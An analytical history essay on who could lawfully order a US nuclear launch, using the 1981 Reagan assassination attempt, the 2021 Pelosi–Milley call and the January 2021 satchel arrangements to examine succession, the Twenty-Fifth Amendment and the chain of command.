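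The best record of the afternoon comes from Richard Allen, the national security adviser, who put his own tape recorder on the conference table. He published excerpts of his choosing through the Hoover Institution (2001), but they give few clock times. Some of the missing times are in White House press transcripts and in memos that participants wrote in the three weeks after the shooting at the request of James Baker, the chief of staff.

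### From the shooting to the operating table

John Hinckley shot Reagan outside the Washington Hilton a little before 2:30 p.m. According to the Reagan Library's *March 30, 1981*, Secret Service agent Jerry Parr pushed Reagan into the limousine and told the driver to head for the White House, then redirected the car to George Washington University Hospital when he realized Reagan was wounded.

Lieutenant Colonel Jose Muratti, the military aide on duty with the satchel, followed in the motorcade. In a memo held by the Reagan Library, Muratti put their arrival at the hospital at 2:44. Doctor Zebra's *Ronald Reagan*, a medical chronology, puts it at 2:35. Reagan walked in and then collapsed. Muratti phoned the White House and asked that another military aide there alert the officer traveling with Bush. He later passed on the news that surgery was imminent. His superior reported that the satchel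 stayed with Reagan throughout.

Bush was in the air over Texas. Haig reached him on a bad connection and shouted at him to turn around. The plane had no secure voice link, so Bush could talk to the White House but could not safely discuss alerts or war plans.

The officials in the Situation Room did not yet know whether Hinckley had acted alone. The Pentagon's first reports indicated that more Soviet submarines than usual were off the East Coast, and CBS News' *The Day Reagan Was Shot* (2001) notes that a Soviet invasion of Poland seemed possible that day. At about 3:30 Edwin Meese, Reagan's counselor, called from the hospital. According to Allen, Meese confirmed that in Bush's absence "the national command authority" rested with Weinberger, and said that Haig was to calm other governments.

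The group also wanted a satchel. Haig said one was near the vice president. Allen knew of a duplicate in a closet in the military aide's office and had someone bring it over. He told CBS News that he kept it under his papers all afternoon and let nobody else have it. There were apparently three satchels, but nobody beside any of them could give a valid order, because Reagan was unconscious or about to be, Bush had not received his powers, and Allen was a staff adviser outside the line of succession. Allen said there was "no security" in holding the case, but he wanted everything at hand in case the worst happened.

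By about 4 p.m. Reagan was in surgery. The operation lasted until 6:20.

### Haig goes to the press room

David Gergen, a White House staff member, asked Haig whether Reagan was under sedation. Haig thought Reagan was not yet on the operating table, but Gergen corrected him. Haig then said that the helm was "right in this chair for now, constitutionally", until Bush arrived. Allen writes that the others knew three people came ahead of Haig in the succession but saw no point in starting a quarrel.

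Upstairs, the deputy press secretary, Larry Speakes, was back from the hospital and facing reporters. One asked who was running the government. "I cannot answer that question at this time," Speakes said. Gergen had a press aide, Frank Ursomarso, hand Speakes a note telling him to leave the podium. Ursomarso then saw Haig coming down the hall. He asked Gergen whether to stop him, and asked again once Haig was speaking. Both times Gergen told him to let Haig go on.

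Haig began speaking at 4:14, according to the transcript in the Reagan Library's *Attempted Assassination of President Reagan March 30, 1981 (11)*. When a reporter asked who was making the decisions, he replied, "Constitutionally, gentlemen, you have the President, the Vice President, and the Secretary of State," and said they ranked in that order. He said that Reagan would transfer the helm to Bush if he decided to, but had not done so. "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House," Haig said, adding that this was pending Bush's return and that he was in close touch with Bush.

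In his answer, Haig left out the two leaders of Congress who rank ahead of the secretary of state in the presidential line of succession. He also described a choice that Reagan, who was under anesthetic, could not make.

Accounts differ on why Haig went up. In *Alexander Haig*, an extract from his 1984 memoir, Haig recalled Allen saying "This is very bad" and agreeing that they had to act. Allen denies this. He had taken the recorder into the next room to talk to Meese by phone, had not heard Speakes, and found no such exchange on the tape. Allen's account is more reliable on this point because of the tape.

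Others shared Haig's alarm. John Kelly, a State Department official, recalled in an oral history from ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that his office had asked the Situation Room to put someone of stature on television. William Casey, the CIA director, was sitting next to Haig and thought it useful and proper for him to go up to the press room.

In his memoir, Haig wrote that he should have said "traditionally" or "administratively" instead of "constitutionally". He wrote that he had meant only that he was the senior cabinet officer present, and that he knew the rules of succession by heart from his time in Nixon's White House. In 2001 he told CBS News that he had been talking about who was running the executive branch, not who would succeed a dead president. William Clark, his former deputy, defended him on the same ground in The American Spectator's *Al Haig Acted Properly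 After 1981 Assassination Attempt, Aide Says*.

"Administratively" is a fair description of what Haig did. Treasury Secretary Donald Regan wrote that he had deferred to Haig out of protocol, and Baker told reporters that the senior staff had agreed on Haig as the "point of contact" in the White House. Haig also promised to check with Bush if anything came up. But he had said "constitutionally" downstairs before he faced any cameras, so the word was not a slip made under pressure from reporters. Allen had not yet made the tapes public when Haig published his explanation.

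### The alert dispute

Haig also told the reporters that "absolutely no alert measures" were necessary. At that moment, according to CBS News, American pilots were climbing into their nuclear bombers on Weinberger's orders.

Weinberger had raised the idea of an alert early in the afternoon, noting that Strategic Air Command went on alert when Kennedy was assassinated. He called it a "standby alert" and told Haig that it did not raise readiness. Admiral Daniel Murphy, Bush's chief of staff, asked whether he was sure it did not mean DEFCON 3 or 4, because they had been through this before with Henry Kissinger, presumably in October 1973. Weinberger assured him it did not. Weinberger later announced that the forces had gone from a normal condition to a standby condition, from which they could move much higher very quickly. Only commanders were to know, to prevent leaks.

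Bomber crews already on round-the-clock duty left their quarters to sit in their planes. Weinberger estimated that this would save three and a half to four minutes. The nearest Soviet submarine was about two minutes closer than normal, presumably in missile flight time.

Haig learned the details when he came back downstairs. "I'm not a liar," he told Weinberger. "I said there had been no increased alert." Weinberger replied that he had not known Haig was going to make a statement. Haig insisted that everyone at the table had agreed not to increase the alert, and asked whether the DEFCON level had gone up. Weinberger did not think the change formally counted as a DEFCON increase. Allen suggested that it was a change within DEFCON 5, and Weinberger agreed. Both were apparently wrong about the number, because Strategic Air Command's normal level was 4, according to Allen's own article.

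Haig was right that nobody had formally raised the DEFCON level, but his statement to the press was still false, because moving crews to their bombers is an alert measure. He may not have understood that this was happening. Haig writes in his memoir that Weinberger left the room for about ten minutes to telephone, then returned and said unequivocally that he had not formally raised the alert and had only informed commanders of the situation. In Allen's selections, however, Weinberger announces the standby condition before Haig goes upstairs, so Haig at least had a chance to hear it.

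Weinberger's explanation also changed. He first told Haig that, given the news of the submarine, it seemed prudent to move the crews and save a few minutes. Later he said he had moved them because of the shooting and would keep them there until he was certain it was an isolated incident. The second reason fits the tapes better, because he had asked for an alert before he knew about the submarine.

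Newspapers soon reported an angry confrontation between Haig and Weinberger, which both men denied. Drew Lewis, the transportation secretary, wrote that the press had exaggerated the disagreement. The tapes do show a sharp argument over whether to change the alert. According to Kelly, Haig thought a change would spoil the impression of normality that Washington was trying to give other governments. Weinberger thought that not having forces in place was a much greater risk than a newspaper rumor.

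Weinberger's precaution was modest and within his authority as defense secretary. The four minutes gained might have saved some bombers from being destroyed on the ground. But if an attack had come while Reagan was in surgery, finding someone with the legal right to decide how to use them would have caused a longer delay.

### Whether anyone could lawfully have ordered a launch

The officials argued about command again that afternoon, while discussing whether to send up the airborne command post, a specially equipped Boeing 747. Weinberger said that until Bush arrived, "the command authority is what I have". Haig laughed, told him to read the Constitution and said, "We can get the vice president any time we want."

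Haig and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger each identified a weakness in the other's position. Haig was right that a defense secretary does not stand in for the president. But reaching Bush by radio would not have produced a lawful launch order either, because he was still only vice president.

| Person | Claim made for him that day | Power to order a launch while Reagan was unconscious |
|---|---|---|
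| Reagan | Speakes said he was still commander in chief | Held launch authority but could not use it |
| Bush | Speakes said he would assume command authority if needed | None before a transfer or Reagan's death |
| Thomas O'Neill, speaker of the House | Next after Bush in the succession | None while Bush was able to serve |
| Haig | Said the helm was his "constitutionally" | None |
| Weinberger | Said he held the command authority | None as a stand-in for Reagan, though secret standing orders may have given him some power in an attack |

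O'Neill played a small part that afternoon. He asked for Secret Service protection after hearing that two senators had it. Regan found that the senators did not have it, gave O'Neill the latest news and persuaded him that he did not need protection.

Bush could have become acting president fairly quickly. Under Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, he would have needed seven of the 13 department heads to join him. Five were in the Situation Room by about 3:30: Haig, Regan, Weinberger, Lewis and Attorney General William French Smith. By then Kenneth Cribb, an aide in the cabinet office, had spoken to seven more by phone. Only the housing secretary was out of direct reach.

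The White House was in touch with 12 of the 13 secretaries before the operation was properly under way, and had a line to Bush. According to a Justice Department opinion written four days later, they could even have sent separate declarations that Reagan was unable to serve. As acting president, Bush would have been entitled to order a launch, and a military aide was traveling with him, but without a secure telephone he would have been in a poor position to run a nuclear war.

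The officials had little guidance. When State Department staff sent for their emergency manual, they found it covered only a president's death. Samuel Gammon, who was there, told ADST that it was still called the Carter-Mondale Book, and that the next day he asked for a new version covering a long incapacity. Regan recommended written guidance on who is in charge when the president and vice president are both absent, and how the secretaries of state and defense rank against each other and the White House staff. He warned that leaving this open could cause delays in a crisis.

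Bush landed at 6:30 and reached the Situation Room at 7:00. According to Casey, he made it clear that he wanted only to support the president and see that business went on. At 8:20 he told reporters that there had been "full and complete communication" all day. Richard Williamson, a White House aide, wrote two days after the shooting that the phone connection between the Situation Room and the hospital had often failed.

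Speakes then tried to explain who had been in command. He described an "automatic assumption of command authority", first by the vice president and then by the defense secretary, that required no declaration. A reporter asked whether anesthesia could trigger this, and Speakes repeated that it was automatic. When he called the arrangement an agreement, Gergen said that it was not one and was "clearly not statutory". Gergen added that they had not spent the afternoon researching the law, and a reporter replied that they should have.

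Like the private arrangement that Reagan would cite in 1985, this one could not have given Bush the powers of the commander in chief.

### What the National Command Authority gave Weinberger

Meese had used the phrase "national command authority", and the Pentagon had to explain it the next morning. The term covers both the president and the defense secretary. The Pentagon's statement said that Weinberger had run the Defense Department all day under a directive of December 1971, "subject to the direction of President Reagan". The statement is in *JGR/Twenty-Fifth Amendment (6 of 8)*, a Reagan Library file kept by John Roberts, then a White House lawyer.

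The Pentagon's claim was narrower than Weinberger's own, because the Pentagon did not say that he had exercised any of the president's powers. It said that whoever lawfully succeeds to the presidency becomes commander in chief and joins the National Command Authority at the same moment. The vice president is therefore not a member until he takes over, which does not match the order Speakes had given reporters.

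The stated purpose of the 1971 directive, number 5100.30, is to define how the parts of the Pentagon's worldwide network of command posts and communications relate to each other and who manages them. One sentence sets the route for orders to carry out the Single Integrated Operational Plan, then the nuclear war plan. They go from the National Command Authorities through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders. Someone reading quickly could take this to mean that either member of the National Command Authorities may start the plan.

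There are good reasons to reject that reading. The sentence describes the route an order takes, not which of the two men may give one. The directive also uses the plural, "Authorities", for two officials with different jobs, whereas Meese's singular sounds like one power that passes from one person to the next. The two officials also have separate successors. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 April that if the defense secretary was dead or disabled, his deputy would receive the president's orders, followed by the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Constitution and the Succession Act determine the president's successors, and the directive does not give the president's job to a defense secretary who outlives him. In any case, the deputy defense secretary who signed the directive could not have changed the law on who exercises presidential power.

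The directive confirmed Weinberger's ordinary military command, which was enough to move bomber crews, but gave him no nuclear authority of his own. In his memoir, Haig conceded that Weinberger stood third in the chain after the president and vice president "on defense matters", but thought the question moot because Bush was due back within hours.

It remains uncertain whether Weinberger had some power from another source. The Journal also reported that every president signs secret orders on taking office, and that Reagan's delegated powers automatically in a military attack or other acute crisis. In certain "limited military situations", some powers would pass to the vice president or the defense secretary. Officials would not say which powers, but stressed that nobody had used them that Monday.

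These orders may have resembled the Furtherance instructions of the 1960s, which also let a defense secretary act if an attack came and the president could not be reached. The Justice Department's opinion left room for such arrangements, so Weinberger might have had permission to retaliate. No public evidence suggests that he could have chosen to start a nuclear war, or that any such permission covered a president who was merely under anesthetic.

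### The papers in Darman's safe

Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, had been preparing a way to transfer power. On Allen's tape he told Haig that the president could "pass the baton" to Bush temporarily, in writing. Such a transfer, under Section 3, requires the president's own declaration, and Allen had already pointed out that Reagan was not conscious. Haig asked whether anyone had looked into the Eisenhower precedent, saying they needed it for public relations.

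An unsigned letter survives that Reagan could have used to transfer power. *Letter to Transfer Power After the Assassination Attempt on Reagan*, on the National Archives' teaching site DocsTeach, dates it 31 March, the day after the shooting, and reports that some aides argued against using it. There were apparently also papers for invoking Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. The columnist William Safire wrote in 1983 that Fielding showed these to Haig and Murphy for discussion at 4:30 p.m.

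Safire drew on *Gambling With History*, a book by the Time reporter Laurence Barrett. In Barrett's account, Richard Darman, Baker's deputy, saw the documents and decided at once to stop the discussion. Darman feared that news of it would raise doubts about Reagan's capacity, and that the cabinet might actually act. He told Fielding, Haig and Murphy that neither the subject nor the papers belonged on the table, offered to take the papers, and locked them in his safe.

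Williamson's memo gives Darman less of the initiative. Williamson wrote that the group gave Darman the documents to hold, on Baker's telephoned instructions. He wrote the memo within two days, but he addressed it to Darman. Safire thought Darman was also Barrett's main source. The two versions are compatible if Darman suggested the idea and Baker approved it.

Safire complained that aides whom the Senate had never confirmed took over a decision, whether to transfer presidential power, that the Constitution gives to the vice president and the cabinet. He has a strong case on the procedure. Darman had no power to stop Bush and seven secretaries from acting, but he could make them less likely to consider it. It is less clear that a transfer was necessary. Speakes said that evening that the medical news had been optimistic almost from the start, and the surgeons finished before Bush landed. But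 Weinberger had moved bomber crews to save four minutes in case of an unlikely attack. By that standard, making a few phone calls so that someone could order a response would also have been a reasonable precaution.

The question came up again on 3 April, when Reagan had an unexplained fever and doctors planned an examination that normally requires anesthesia or heavy sedation. The CIA was worried that the Soviet Union was about to invade Poland. Barrett writes that Meese, Baker, Darman and another senior aide, Michael Deaver, secretly considered using the amendment. They decided that it would cause confusion and undercut their assurances that Reagan was recovering, and asked the doctors to limit the painkiller instead.

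### The missing card

Reagan may also have lost the authentication card that proved his identity. In the usual version of the story, the FBI took his suit and wallet as evidence, with the card inside, and kept the card for two days. Military officers, including the aide with the satchel, tried and failed to stop the agents.

The public evidence for this story is thin. A thread on the Straight Dope message board, *Reagan Assassination Attempt Two-fer*, quotes it from Wikipedia, and the official records only partly support it. Nurses did cut off Reagan's suit, and Muratti wrote in a memo that David Fischer, an aide to Reagan, told him someone had searched the president's clothing. Censors blacked out the next part of the memo, so it is unclear who searched it, what they were looking for and whether they found it. When a reporter asked that evening where "the man with the black bag" was, Speakes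 would not discuss it but said there had been no problems.

If the story is true, the loss made no difference during the operation, because Reagan could not have used the card and the FBI could not have launched anything with it. It would have mattered more once he woke. By about 8 p.m. Cribb was telling cabinet members that Reagan was conscious, but Reagan had a breathing tube in his throat until 3 a.m. and communicated by writing notes. For those seven hours he held launch authority but could not have read a code aloud to the command center, even with the card.

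At about 7:15 a.m. on 31 March, Baker, Meese and Deaver visited Reagan, and he signed a bill on dairy prices. If the FBI still had his authentication card, he could not have authenticated a launch order in the normal way that morning unless someone had brought him a replacement.

Dennis O'Leary, a doctor speaking for the hospital, told reporters that morning that Reagan was "quite capable of making decisions". *The attempted Reagan assassination* (van der Voort, 2016) quotes, without a date, Allen's less reassuring memory of a visit to the hospital. Allen recalled telling Reagan that they were having a national security briefing that day, and Reagan saying "Okay" in a very weak voice. Allen then told him that he had just had the briefing, and congratulated him. Nobody had to certify that Reagan was fit to resume his powers, because he had never given them up.

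## The call between Pelosi and Milley on 8 January 2021

On the morning of 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, the Democratic speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, telephoned General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She thought Trump was unhinged and wanted to know what would stop him from ordering a nuclear strike in his last 12 days in office. Milley assured her that the launch process was safe. He then called in officers who would help handle a launch order and went over the procedure with them, including his own part in it. Trump was still president, and neither Pelosi nor Milley had any launch authority.

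Pelosi described the call in a letter to House Democrats the same day. Milley gave his account in a memorandum and in Senate testimony on 28 September 2021, and in November he answered questions from the House committee investigating the riot. By then he was defending himself, because two weeks before the Senate hearing news outlets had reported the contents of *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who had a transcript of the call. *Woodward/Costa book*, a CNN report by Gangel, Herb and Stuart, says the book describes Milley taking secret action to limit Trump. On the same day, PBS NewsHour broadcast a somewhat different version from defense officials.

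| Point in dispute | Milley's memorandum and testimony | *Peril* | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's state of mind | He told Pelosi he was not qualified to judge it | He told Pelosi he agreed with her "on everything" | House investigators read him similar words and he replied "That's right" |
| How the meeting came about | He convened it after Pelosi's call | It was unscheduled and secret | A defense official called it a routine quarterly check-in |
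| What he wanted from the officers | To refresh everyone on the procedures | To make sure he was involved in any launch | The official said he wanted a call about any nuclear order |
| Whether the officers promised anything | He does not mention a promise | Each confirmed aloud that they understood | The official said they confirmed they would call him |
| His calls to China's top general | Civilian officials knew and helped arrange them | They went through a back channel | Officials said the Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted the same message sent |

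### What Pelosi asked and what Milley promised

Pelosi wrote in a letter, published in full by the television station KEYT in *Read*, that she had spoken to Milley about "available precautions" for preventing an unstable president from starting hostilities or ordering a nuclear strike. The letter does not give his answer, but she said elsewhere that he had assured her steps were in place, according to the Associated Press' *Pelosi pushes for impeachment with Democrats increasingly concerned about Trump’s access* (2021). She also told colleagues that commanders could refuse a launch order on the advice of lawyers, according to Petti's *Milley-Pelosi comms on nuclear launch codes* (2021), a reporter's request for records of the call. Milley's side said in a one-sentence statement that Pelosi had started the call and that he had answered her questions about the process.

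In his memorandum to the Senate, *General Milley’s 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi*, Milley wrote that several of his staff were in the room. The line was not secure, so he kept to a general description. He told Pelosi that the president was the sole launch authority "but he doesn't launch them alone", and repeatedly assured her that there was "no chance of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch".

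Most of that assurance did not address Pelosi's concern. She was worried that Trump might order a launch, not about an accident or a rogue officer, and a launch he ordered would have been authorized because he was the president. Only the word "illegal" addressed her concern, and Milley was relying on other officers to recognize an illegal order and refuse it. Knight-Boyle thinks they very probably would, but Milley could not have known enough to say "no chance".

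In the transcript in *Peril*, Milley promises more. An NBC News report, *Milley acted to prevent Trump from misusing nuclear weapons, war with China*, quotes him saying the military would not allow anything "crazy, illegal, immoral or unethical". But a crazy order can be lawful, and officers have to obey lawful orders. Milley had no power to block an order, so he could not guarantee that a reckless one would fail. He was probably trying to calm a frightened caller, but Pelosi could reasonably have concluded that the chairman had a veto.

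The accounts also differ on what Milley said about Trump's mental state. In his spoken Senate testimony, Milley said he had told Pelosi that he was "not qualified to determine the mental health of the President" (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). Neither his memorandum nor his written statement includes that remark. In November, a House investigator read him a version of the call in which Pelosi said Trump was crazy and Milley agreed "a hundred percent" with everything she had said. He replied, "That's right. And I was, you know, talking to the Speaker of the House," according to Mediaite's *‘Extraordinary Moment’: Jan. 6 Committee Reveals Gen. Milley Agreed With Pelosi*.

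Milley very likely did say something of the kind, since sources on Capitol Hill had also confirmed it to PBS NewsHour. His reply to the investigator is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigator had gone on to summarize his assurances about the launch process, and "That's right" may have referred mainly to those. His next words also sound like an excuse for having been polite. He could have said both things in the call, in which case he told the senators only about the more discreet one.

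Milley also had reason to worry. He told the House committee that on 7 January Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, had described the president to him as "very emotional", according to Air Force Times' *Everything we know Gen. Milley has told the Jan. 6 panel* (2022).

### The meeting in Milley's office

After the call, Milley brought together the vice chairman, a watch officer from the National Military Command Center, the Joint Staff's director and its heads of intelligence and operations, and a few others. His memorandum describes a short meeting to "refresh on these procedures", which more junior staff practice every day. He also immediately told the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, about Pelosi's call.

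In *Peril*'s more dramatic account, Milley told the officers, "No matter what you are told, you do the procedure," and added that he was part of that procedure. He then looked at each of them in turn and asked them to confirm that they understood. Woodward and Costa write that he considered their answers an oath.

Milley's memorandum supports the book's account of the timing. ABC7 Chicago's *Top general took steps to prevent Trump from taking military action* reports that the book calls the meeting unscheduled, and Milley wrote that he convened it after Pelosi's call. The defense official who told PBS NewsHour about a quarterly check-in may have meant another meeting that month, or may have wanted this one to sound ordinary. An official with that motive would be a good source on the officers' promise, because the promise did not sound ordinary.

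Whether Milley added a condition to the launch process depends on what he told the officers. If he only reminded them that the procedure includes the chairman, he added nothing. If he asked them to call him about any nuclear order, he added little, provided the procedure already had them do so. But if he told them to hold a president's order until he had joined the call, he made his participation a condition of launch.

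Gangel and colleagues write that Milley told the officers not to take orders from anyone unless he was involved. That is their summary, and the words they quote from the book don't go that far. The defense official described only a promise to call. The evidence better fits a pointed reminder, with a request to be told, than a veto.

Milley's instruction to follow the procedure "no matter what you are told" was awkward because the president can change the procedure or cut it short. If Trump had told the command center to leave Milley out, the officers would have had to choose between the president's instruction and the promise they had just made to Milley in person. Knight-Boyle points out that they were not obliged to follow Milley's request, and that Milley might have had little power to stop an order even if they had called him.

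Milley had recently received an order issued without the usual advice. Signed on 11 November 2020, it directed him to withdraw all US forces from Afghanistan by 15 January. According to *Peril*, two Trump loyalists had drafted it in secret. Milley told the Senate in *Statement of General Mark A. Milley* (2021) that, after further discussion of the risks, a new order on 17 November replaced it with a smaller reduction. This is a good argument for insisting on procedure, since the president's advisers changed a decision once they knew about it. However, they had six days, which they would not have had with a nuclear order.

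### Chain of command and chain of communication

Milley wrote, "By law, I am not in the chain of command," but he said he was in the "chain of communication". The chain of command consists of the people who can give an order and those who must carry it out. The chain of communication, as he uses the term, also includes people who pass on orders and give advice. The chairman can therefore relay a president's launch order or argue against it, but he cannot issue, approve or cancel it.

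Federal law makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then Milley, the president's principal military adviser. Under a command plan that Trump signed, communications between the president or the defense secretary and the top commanders go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". Pentagon directives also make him responsible for the system that connects the president to the command center, and he sets out its procedures in ten classified volumes.

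The qualification "unless otherwise directed" lets a president go around the chairman. Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that nothing stops a president from giving the order directly to the commander of Strategic Command, who would then have to judge for himself whether it was legal. James Joyner of Marine Corps University said that the chairman has "zero authority to countermand the president", although orders ordinarily pass through him. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021) quote both in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*.

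The sources disagree about whether the defense secretary is in the chain of command for a nuclear launch. Greenberg and Jacobson write that by law the president's order goes to the secretary and then to Strategic Command. PBS NewsHour reported that the secretary is not in the chain, which fits better with published descriptions of the launch process, in which the president speaks directly to the command center. The chairman is outside the chain in both accounts.

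In practice the chairman may have more influence than this suggests. The watch officer at the command center works in a system that the chairman runs, and Milley's memorandum refers to "my" watch officer. If the chairman asked that officer to wait, the officer might well do so, even though the chairman has no right to delay a valid order.

### Whether a decision conference is required

Milley's memorandum says that a decision conference "is required for authentication and to verify presidential orders". It lists the defense secretary, the chairman and legal counsel among the primary participants, and says the purpose is to inform the president fully and discuss "legality and proportionality". Read alone, this could suggest that a president must hear from a lawyer before launching.

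Other accounts contradict that. The Congressional Research Service cites Milley's memorandum but concludes that the president does not need anyone's agreement. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher writes that the president can order a launch without consulting anyone. Greenberg and Jacobson quote a Pentagon handbook that says the president "will consider" the advice of senior advisers, including the chairman, but Cohn told them that the president does not have to consult the chairman.

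The accounts are easier to reconcile if authentication and advice are separate parts of the conference. A president has to read out the code to a command center, which requires some kind of call. But no public account describes the chairman or a lawyer as holding any part of the code, so the center could presumably authenticate the president without them. Knight-Boyle's description supports this reading, because in it the conference can go ahead without advisers who can't be reached, and the president can ignore those who join. Milley's memorandum lists participants but gives no minimum number.

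Alternatively, the classified directives may require the center to bring in the advisers. Officers would then be right to try, but the president issues or can change the main directives, so a president on the line could presumably tell them to stop. Outsiders can't settle this because all the procedures Milley cites are secret.

If satellites have detected missiles and the chairman doesn't pick up the phone, the officers should go ahead without him. Otherwise, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing one general. If no attack is under way and a president calls with an order that the chairman has heard nothing about, a delay of an hour would do little harm. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PolitiFact that an order which did not come through Milley "should raise red flags" and that officers should investigate before reacting.

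If the chairman joins the call and objects that a lawful strike is unwise or even reckless, the president can overrule him, and the order would probably go through. If he objects that the strike is illegal, his opinion and the lawyer's would matter, but the officers who have to carry out the order would still decide whether to obey it.

The memorandum does not mention checking whether the caller still holds the president's powers. A decision conference would be a good time to check, because the defense secretary would probably know if the cabinet had just declared the president unable to serve. The command plan that Milley cites allows for "duly deputized alternates or successors" to the president and the secretary, but his summary of it does not specify who decides that someone has become one.

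### Civilian control

Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, wrote to President Joe Biden that Milley's conduct threatened "to tear apart our nation's longstanding principle of civilian control of the military" and that Biden should fire him. A post on the blog Outside the Beltway made the charge in its title, *Milley's Soft Coup*. Some of Milley's critics also opposed Trump. Alexander Vindman, an Army officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment, said that Milley had broken the chain of command and should resign.

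The critics had grounds beyond the meeting. According to *Peril*, Milley also told the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA to watch everything closely, which his memorandum does not mention. Milley wrote in the memorandum that he told Miller about Pelosi's call, but not that he told Miller what he had asked the officers to confirm. Miller later said he had not authorized Milley's calls to China and that Milley should resign.

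According to *Peril*, Milley had told his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, in an October call that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack. Milley told the Senate that intelligence showed China feared an attack, that he was certain Trump did not intend one, and that civilian officials had coordinated both that call and the one on 8 January. Eleven people attended the January call, and Milley told Meadows and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo about it soon afterwards. Joyner thought it would be sound for Milley to reassure Li on the record but "highly inappropriate" for him to say that he would refuse an order to attack.

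Milley defended the meeting by saying he never tried to alter the launch process, "usurp authority" or put himself in the chain of command. He said his job was to make sure the president was fully informed, which he could not do unless somebody called him. Cohn said that no rules limit what a chairman can discuss with commanders, and that whether this discussion was improper depended entirely on what Milley said. John Pike, a defense analyst, thought it reasonable for officers to discuss what an unlawful order might look like. Biden kept Milley in his post.

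Judging by the words *Peril* quotes, Milley stayed within his role, but only narrowly. Telling the officers to hold back a valid order would have been as serious an overstep as James Schlesinger's reported instruction in 1974, if that instruction covered nuclear weapons. Milley was wrong to ask the officers for the promise, because an officer who had just given it might have waited for him during a real attack. He could have avoided this by telling them to call him but not to wait. He could also have asked Miller, a civilian and his superior, to lead the meeting.

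### What a speaker can do about launch authority

Pelosi could ask Milley questions but not give him orders. A speaker has no part in the launch process and cannot cancel the president's authentication card. The speaker would receive launch authority only after resigning from the House, and only if the president and vice president were gone or unable to serve. Vice President Mike Pence was able to serve and had his own satchel.

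Pelosi had no role herself, but she could put pressure on people who did. Khan (2021), in *Pelosi, calling Trump 'an unstable president,' seeks to prevent his access*, reported her letter alongside her call for Pence to use the Twenty-Fifth Amendment. She and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had telephoned Pence the day before, and she was still waiting for an answer. A speaker has no vote on a declaration of inability. If Pence and the cabinet had made one on 8 January, Pence would have gained launch authority at once. Trump could have contested it, but Congress would have had up to 21 days to decide and he had only 12 days left in office, so his term might have ended before either house had to vote.

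Pelosi's letter also threatened impeachment. The House can impeach a president by a simple majority, but the president keeps every power of the office unless two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. The House impeached Trump on 13 January, and he kept launch authority until noon on 20 January.

A speaker can also try to change the law. According to Talking Points Memo's *Pelosi Discussing Options To Stop ‘Unhinged President’ From Accessing Nuclear Codes*, House Democrats planned a bill to create a Commission on Presidential Capacity to review a president's fitness. The commission could have taken the cabinet's place in declaring Trump unable to serve, but only with Pence's agreement, and Trump could have vetoed the bill.

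Other bills would restrict launch authority itself, some by requiring a second official to agree. It is unclear whether Congress has that power. The Federation of American Scientists' *President’s Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* called the question unresolved when the Senate held a hearing on it in 2017. Dumbacher notes that few members have signed on to recent bills to limit a first strike and thinks the bills are unlikely to advance. H.R. 8902, a more modest bill listed by the Congressional Research Service, would require the defense secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when Congress has not declared war. A speaker would then at least hear about the order before the launch, if the order went through the secretary.

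## Two nuclear satchels in January 2021: the Capitol riot and the inauguration

During both the Capitol riot and the inauguration in January 2021, the officers who might have received a launch order knew who had the authority to give one. On 6 January, two days before Pelosi telephoned Milley, Vice President Mike Pence hurried down a Capitol staircase to escape rioters, and a Coast Guard officer followed him with a nuclear satchel. On 20 January, one military aide accompanied Donald Trump to Florida with a satchel while another waited with one near Joe Biden in Washington. Launch authority passed from Trump to Biden at noon.

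### Why the vice president has a satchel

The vice president's satchel is for use if the president's powers pass to the vice president. The White House took a long time to make providing one routine. Burr (2025), in *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’*, writes that John F. Kennedy's military aides sent one to Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who returned it. Johnson later suggested that he found having an aide with a satchel nearby disconcerting.

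When a gunman killed Kennedy in Dallas in November 1963, a warrant officer took the president's satchel to the hospital room where Johnson was waiting. A military aide briefed Johnson on it during the flight back to Washington. This improvised handover worked because Johnson was in the same building as Kennedy. Even so, as far as is known, Johnson did not give a satchel to his own vice president, Hubert Humphrey.

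Jimmy Carter, who wanted the vice president to be a partner in national security, assigned a nuclear satchel to Walter Mondale. The National Security Archive's *The Presidential “Football” From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023) also describes records of a satchel kept permanently at Mondale's official residence. Later administrations continued to assign satchels to vice presidents, and JD Vance has one now.

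The vice president's satchel is identical to the president's and must always be ready, according to a CNN report that KTVZ ran as *Military officials were unaware of potential danger to Pence’s ‘nuclear football’*. But the vice president has no right to order a launch until the president dies or the president's powers are transferred.

It is less clear whether the equipment itself would work before then. A defense official told CNN that the military did not have to deactivate Pence's system on 6 January. The Hill's *Impeachment video shows Pence had ‘nuclear football’*, citing the same official, reported that the system was never activated. A new president could immediately use a system that is always on, but if someone has to switch it on, that person must first learn that the president is dead or that the cabinet has acted.

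### How close the rioters came

Pence was at the Capitol to preside over the count of electoral votes that made Biden president. Rioters broke into the building at about 2:13 p.m. Secret Service agents kept Pence in his office, just off the Senate floor, while they cleared a route, and moved him at 2:26. Roll Call quotes a White House security official who told the House committee investigating the riot that agents were "starting to fear for their own lives" and had called relatives to say goodbye.

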